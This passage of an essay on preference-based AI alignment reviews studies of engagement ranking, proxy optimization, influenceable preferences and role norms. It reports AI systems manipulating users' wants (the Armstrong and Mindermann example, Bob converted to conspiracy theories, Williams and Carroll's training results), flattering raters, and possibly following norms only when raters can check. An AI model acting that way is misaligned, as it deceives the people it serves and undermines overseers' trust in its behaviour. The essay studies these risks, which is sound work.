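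In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets without knowing which set each one came from.

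Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter picked to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets, and those picks expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so a system that learned only from their behaviour would have scored that ranking as better for them. An average over all tweets would also have hidden the lower ratings for political picks.

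Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty each, by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may want to see those attacks even on reflection, or the pool may have contained too few civil tweets from opponents, since engagement had selected about half of it. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely removed the problem, but that rule reflected the researchers' preference rather than the users'.

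The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one by one is unlike scrolling. Still, the study is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can conflict.

### What more data can and can't correct

How much additional data helps depends on the kind of distortion. Suppose each observation of how much someone wants a product has a random error of about 10 points. The average of 100 independent observations has an error of about 1 point, and the average of 10,000 has an error of about 0.1. This regressional error shrinks as evidence accumulates, though more slowly if a few errors are enormous. If an impulse also makes every observation 5 points too high, the estimate is still 5 points too high after 10,000 observations, and the system has become very confident in it.

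More data doesn't remove extremal distortion when it comes from the same familiar range. In the earlier sugar example, someone who could never get more than two portions a day always did better with more. A system trained on a million choices by such people would learn that more sugar is better, but not that seven portions do harm. To learn that, it would need to observe people who have had seven portions, with some measure of how they are doing other than whether they took the sugar.

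Causal failures can distort the record of choices. If a drug strengthens the habit of taking it without doing any good, each new dose looks like further evidence that the user values it. More observations then show more accurately how strong the habit is, but not how much the drug is worth to the user. Estimating that worth requires evidence that the drug doesn't directly affect, such as whether the user still sees his friends.

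More data can make the inference worse when the distortion is adversarial. A company that knows more about its customers can tempt them more effectively, and the resulting purchases add misleading data about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that they love the product.

Such a system can have a reason to manipulate people even if it is trying to satisfy their wants. This is separate from the danger that training on users' approval will teach it to manipulate them. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that a man's existing wants are his real ones, and it can satisfy them to the value of 10. It could also persuade him to want something very easy to supply. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that this new want would be just as real, in which case satisfying it would be worth 300. If not,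 the man gets nothing he really wants. The expected value of persuading him is 0.05 × 300, or 15, which is more than 10, so the system persuades him. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest detecting this by checking whether the man now does badly by his own reward function, but that check requires knowing his reward function.

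## Whether human preferences should be the alignment target

Even if an AI system could infer everyone's preferences without error, its builders would still have to decide whether it should satisfy them. The evidence about evolution doesn't settle this. Human motives may be failed proxies for genetic fitness, but it doesn't follow that anyone should promote fitness. A system that did so would hide couples' contraceptives and send men to donate sperm. Similarly, a woman may love the sea because her parents moved to the coast for her father's job, but she has no reason to care about the job when she decides where to live.

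The history of a motive still helps us predict when it will mislead people. The taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, so we can expect it to mislead people in a supermarket. But being misled here means ending up worse off in health, in pleasure or by standards they would accept on reflection. An AI's builders therefore mainly need to know how well a person's preferences track that person's own good.

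Most current alignment methods rely on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers train the system to score well with that model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the thinking behind such methods "preferentist". This thinking assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences, and that an aligned system should satisfy them too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that these methods treat preferences as if everyone shared them and they never changed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives examples of preferences that diverge from wellbeing, such as preferring flattery over truth or quick answers over understanding.

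### Two proxies in series

A system trained on preferences is two steps away from a person's good. Its model is a proxy for her preferences, and her preferences are a proxy for her good. In the simplest case each step adds independent, normally distributed noise:

preference = good + preference error
model score = preference + model error

Suppose the good, the error in people's preferences and the model's error in predicting those preferences each have a variance of 1. The model's score then has a variance of 3, and the good accounts for a third of it, so an option that scores 3 has an expected good of 1. Even with a perfect model, an option that scores 3 has an expected good of only 1.5, because half the variation in preferences is still error.

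A score of 3 is rarer under the perfect model, so it is fairer to compare equally rare scores. For an option that scores two standard deviations above average, the expected good is 1.15 with the noisy model, 1.41 with the perfect model of preferences and 2 with a perfect measure of the good. Perfecting the model of preferences therefore closes only about 30 per cent of the gap between the noisy model and a perfect measure of the good.

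The gap is wider if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, as when a user overvalues confident answers and the model also scores them too highly. If the errors were identical, an option that scored 3 would have an expected good of only 0.6.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, selecting the top 1 per cent of options is safe only if the correlation between the measure and the goal is about 0.99995. In the example above, the correlation between the model score and the good is 0.58.

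### Features missing from the proxy

A proxy can also ignore part of what is good for a person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features, each of which a person would like more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features, and the AI system's objective depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

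To prove this, suppose the system has finished optimizing and a feature missing from its objective is still above its minimum. The system could lower that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. This would raise its score, so it couldn't have finished optimizing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a content feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The feed's overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no feature can fall below 0 and a chronological feed starts with values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. The designers tell the system to raise revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than wellbeing. The feed might improve at first, reaching the best possible total of 20 when every feature is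 at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1. In their own version, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the feed eventually lost value whichever two features they put in the objective.

A system that learns from a person's preferences can miss something important, either because her desires leave it out or because the data does. Her craving for crisps doesn't depend on the state of her arteries, and a record of her purchases doesn't show how much she enjoyed cooking. People who pursue an incomplete desire usually stop when they run out of money or get bored, but a powerful system might keep pursuing it on their behalf.

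The theorem does not show that the final state is worse than the starting one. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with a world that contains only happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and value is their sum. Resources limit them as follows:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though it loses all its beauty.

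Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective becomes as bad as one likes. Neth objects that their conditions rule out any limit on how bad things can get, though proxies can obviously fail even if there is one. He proposes two others:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state contains more than the minimum of at least one missing feature. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
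- Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both hold in the world that starts with 3 of each, but only Minimal Balance holds in the world that starts with 2. Actual Balance is more useful for deciding whether to let a system maximize someone's preferences. It holds if the system ignores something already in that person's life, such as sleep, and nothing else could make up for losing all of it. This seems true of most people and most apps.

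Neth also measures how far pursuing a proxy falls short of pursuing the true goal. In his example, maximizing happiness alone leaves the world about 2.4 short of the best total. Finding and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less than that.

These results concern the end of an optimization process and don't show how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the missing features fixed, or letting people revise the objective as their priorities change. Neth replies that anyone who could measure every feature and its importance wouldn't need a proxy. He considers a simpler policy of stopping when things start to get worse. That requires people to be able to switch the system off and to notice the harm in time, and some harms, such as those of smoking, often go unnoticed for decades.

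An objective can also fail by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose finishing a project is worth 100 points, and the next one takes 50 days to set up. Finishing each project as soon as it is ready earns about 2 points a day. If the objective also gives 5 points for each day a project is nearly finished, the highest-scoring policy is to get one project nearly finished and leave it there. Human preferences contain many such rewards, since natural selection made people want food and avoid pain for their own sake.

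### Whether imperfect values lead to ruin

Some writers on AI safety conclude that a sufficiently powerful optimizer with any error in its values would destroy nearly everything people care about. Critics respond with the example of a man who cares about his brother but surely has an imperfect idea of what his brother wants. Suppose the man lives for centuries and becomes enormously intelligent. If every such error led to ruin, he would eventually make his brother's life terrible by the brother's own standards. The critics do not believe he would, so they reject the argument that any error in values leads to ruin.

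Defenders of the argument reply that natural selection built concern for relatives into people over many generations, and that an AI would have no such history. They add that people don't search through enough plans for their errors to matter much. Critics answer that this history doesn't explain why the concern would survive a great increase in intelligence. They also point out that a person can foresee that rating a trillion plans and picking the highest-rated one would probably mean picking a plan he had misjudged, so he can choose in some other way.

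The example relies on introspection by people who have never had such power, which is weak evidence about what they would do with it. But the critics are right that a mistaken value can be less harmful than a missing one. In Neth's example, a system that gives beauty a quarter of its true weight ends with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, a total of 6. The total is only 4.25 if the system ignores beauty, and the best possible total is 6.64.

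That result depends on happiness becoming harder to produce as it increases. If each extra unit were only as hard to produce as the last, even a slightly undervalued feature could end up at zero. The man would also presumably listen if his brother complained, unlike a system with a fixed objective.

### Following people's actual choices

The simplest response to the gap between preferences and a person's good is to let people have what they choose. The best argument for this is that someone has to set the standard for any correction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that choosing one set of preferences as correct already involves a value judgement. A company that does this for its users may impose one judgement on millions of people, and it has interests of its own. It is also most likely to overrule people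 whose tastes its staff don't share, such as a heavy drinker who knows and accepts the risks.

This is a strong argument against refusing people what they ask for, but a much weaker one for building a system that maximizes how often they ask. A waiter who brings a third dessert respects the diner's order. Another waiter might study which lighting, music and menus lead diners to order a third dessert, and choose them accordingly. He never refuses an order either, but respect for the diners' choices doesn't explain what he is doing. A feed that learns from engagement resembles the second waiter.

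A user's choices can also conflict, as when someone blocks an app at breakfast and wants it at midnight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that preferences operate at several levels and that it is unclear which has authority. A system that obeys the most recent request has therefore also adopted a standard for which preference counts, though perhaps one that is easier to defend than its developer's opinion about when the user should sleep.

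Following people's choices works best in narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality and a narrow tool can do only limited damage. They object to extending it to an assistant that helps someone for years with most of what she does.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

Over years, an AI assistant may also change what its user wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Whether it refuses or helps, the assistant respects what Alice wanted at one time and overrules what she wanted at another.

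If developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied and approve of what the assistant did, though the prospect would have horrified her at the start.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the value of an action depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can influence. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it converts him, and each one after that is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories has a total value of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

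Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob but cause other problems. For example, a short-sighted system would choose clickbait, which a system that planned further ahead would avoid, because clickbait pleases users immediately and loses their trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
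| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person later approves |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may prevent people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system can often do almost nothing |
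| Those at the next moment only | Quick forms of influence remain, and the system is less capable |
| One set that someone judges correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All those the person could come to have, with no action that any of them ranks below doing nothing | Often no action qualifies |

An AI system that keeps to a person's original preferences can still change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, even after his preferences had changed and he wanted to stop.

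These examples are tiny and their numbers are invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. But Williams and Carroll found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training can produce the kind of behaviour these examples illustrate. Ordinary testing may miss such effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that developers often test an algorithm on a fixed dataset, although once in use it changes the people who supply its later data.

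These problems are most damaging to the view that AI should be aligned to people's actual choices, because a system can meet that standard by changing what people choose. *Constructive Alignment* argues that satisfied preferences alone can't show whether a system respects people or has shaped what they want. Banning all influence would go too far, since people go to tutors and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of which wishes count.

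### Aiming at considered preferences

Another answer is to align AI to people's considered preferences. The standard is still the person's own, so nobody else has to decide that health matters more than pleasure. If Alice has forgotten what her doctor told her, the assistant can remind her and let her decide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, which works when preferences change because people learn facts or discover what they enjoy. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a more ambitious version for humanity as a whole that aims at what people would endorse after further reflection.

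It is hard to decide how to idealize someone's preferences, because people sometimes change without becoming better informed. A man may practise the violin for years partly so that he will come to love it, and a woman may care about different things after she has a child. Neither the earlier nor the later preferences are obviously more rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people can adapt their preferences to an oppressive or addictive environment. A woman who has learned to expect very little may reflect on her preferences from that starting point and end up endorsing her low expectations. An AI that removed those expectations before idealizing her preferences would have to decide which of her other attitudes to keep.

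Current training data do little to distinguish deep values from passing preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that values and preferences form a hierarchy, but that standard methods treat a moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of feedback. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, human raters considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the training process combined their judgements into a single reward.

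A person's hypothetical preferences are also harder to predict than her actual ones, so correcting her preferences may reduce the preference error but increase the model error. In the example with two proxies, if the correction halves the variance of the preference error and doubles the variance of the model error, the expected good for an option two standard deviations above average falls from 1.15 to 1.07. A system that guesses what someone would want on reflection can therefore serve her worse than one that follows her instructions.

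This is a reason to let people reflect for themselves. An assistant could give Alice the relevant facts, suggest that she wait ten minutes, or apply a limit she had set in advance. It would then have evidence of her considered preference instead of a prediction of it. But the facts it chose to mention would still influence that preference.

### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, as a vegetarian may prefer lentils to lamb because she cares about animals. They say an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. We already judge librarians this way. A good librarian finds the book a reader wants, even if the librarian thinks it is rubbish, and doesn't choose books to maximize visits.

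They propose that a general-purpose AI should aim to be a good assistant. It admits that it is unsure what someone wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them. It might remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask whether she has really changed her mind.

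Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, even if its users describe it differently. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Their judgements are evidence about a standard, so the aim is to meet that standard rather than to satisfy the raters.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate standards they can all accept, with different standards for different systems. They reject simply adding up everyone's preferences. If a company asked users whether they would enjoy a system that could generate copyrighted stories, most might say yes, and a majority vote would ignore the writers' objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a single AI that maximized humanity's combined preferences would be unrealistic, because its developers would face commercial and political pressures,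 and dangerous, because it would concentrate so much power.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should meet a fixed minimum that no one's preferences can override, because even coherent and locally accepted preferences have often driven societies towards collapse. It proposes that a system aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This minimum is easier to check than the ideal of a good assistant, but lawfulness is a poor standard where the laws themselves are terrible, as some have been.

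Goodhart's law still applies to role norms, because a rater's judgement of helpfulness is a proxy too. A model trained on it can learn to seem helpful, much as ChatGPT learned to flatter. The norms also bring back the question of what is good for a person. To respect a gambler's values, an assistant has to distinguish them from his cravings. The makers of a companion app might also persuade everyone negotiating the norms that a good companion should be hard to leave.

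The main advantage of norms is that they can set limits instead of quantities to maximize. An assistant can fully comply with a rule against flattery, but it can nearly always raise a satisfaction score further. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the features left out of the score fall to their minimum because the system keeps raising the score. Developers lose this advantage if they turn a norm into a score and train a model to maximize that score, which is how RLHF normally works.

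### Evidence that would favour each answer

A year-long trial could compare the three answers directly by giving each participant one of three assistants: one that follows requests, one that acts on predictions of their considered preferences, or one that follows agreed norms for an assistant. Before starting, participants would write down what they hoped to achieve and what influence they would object to. Their satisfaction at the end wouldn't be enough to judge the assistants, because an assistant might have changed what satisfied them. The researchers would also need a group with no assistant, and measures that the assistants couldn't easily affect, such as medical tests and reports from friends.

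The case for following actual choices would be strongest if people with the obedient assistant achieved their original aims as well as the others did, and had changed no more than people without an assistant. It would also be stronger if the corrections mostly reflected the developers' tastes. To test this, teams with different politics and habits could build the correcting assistants separately. If each team's assistant steered people towards that team's way of life, the worry about imposed standards would be justified.

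The main test for considered preferences is whether different ways of idealizing a person produce the same preferences. Researchers could predict what patients would decide about an operation after a week of reflection, and then give them the facts and the week. Some patients would hear about the risks first and others about the benefits. If the predictions were accurate and the order made little difference, an AI would have a definite target. If the order changed many decisions, the researchers would have to choose an order, and their choice would partly determine what the patients "really" wanted.

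The case for using role norms as the target would be strengthened most by evidence that people who disagree about how to live still agree on what an assistant should do. Researchers could ask religious and secular people, or drinkers and teetotallers, about the same cases, such as how an assistant should respond to Alice, to the gambler or to the contented heavy drinker. If people agreed only on easy cases, such as not lying about a booking, that would justify a minimum standard but not a complete target. Developers would also need to show that a system trained on the norms still followed them when its raters couldn't tell whether it had.
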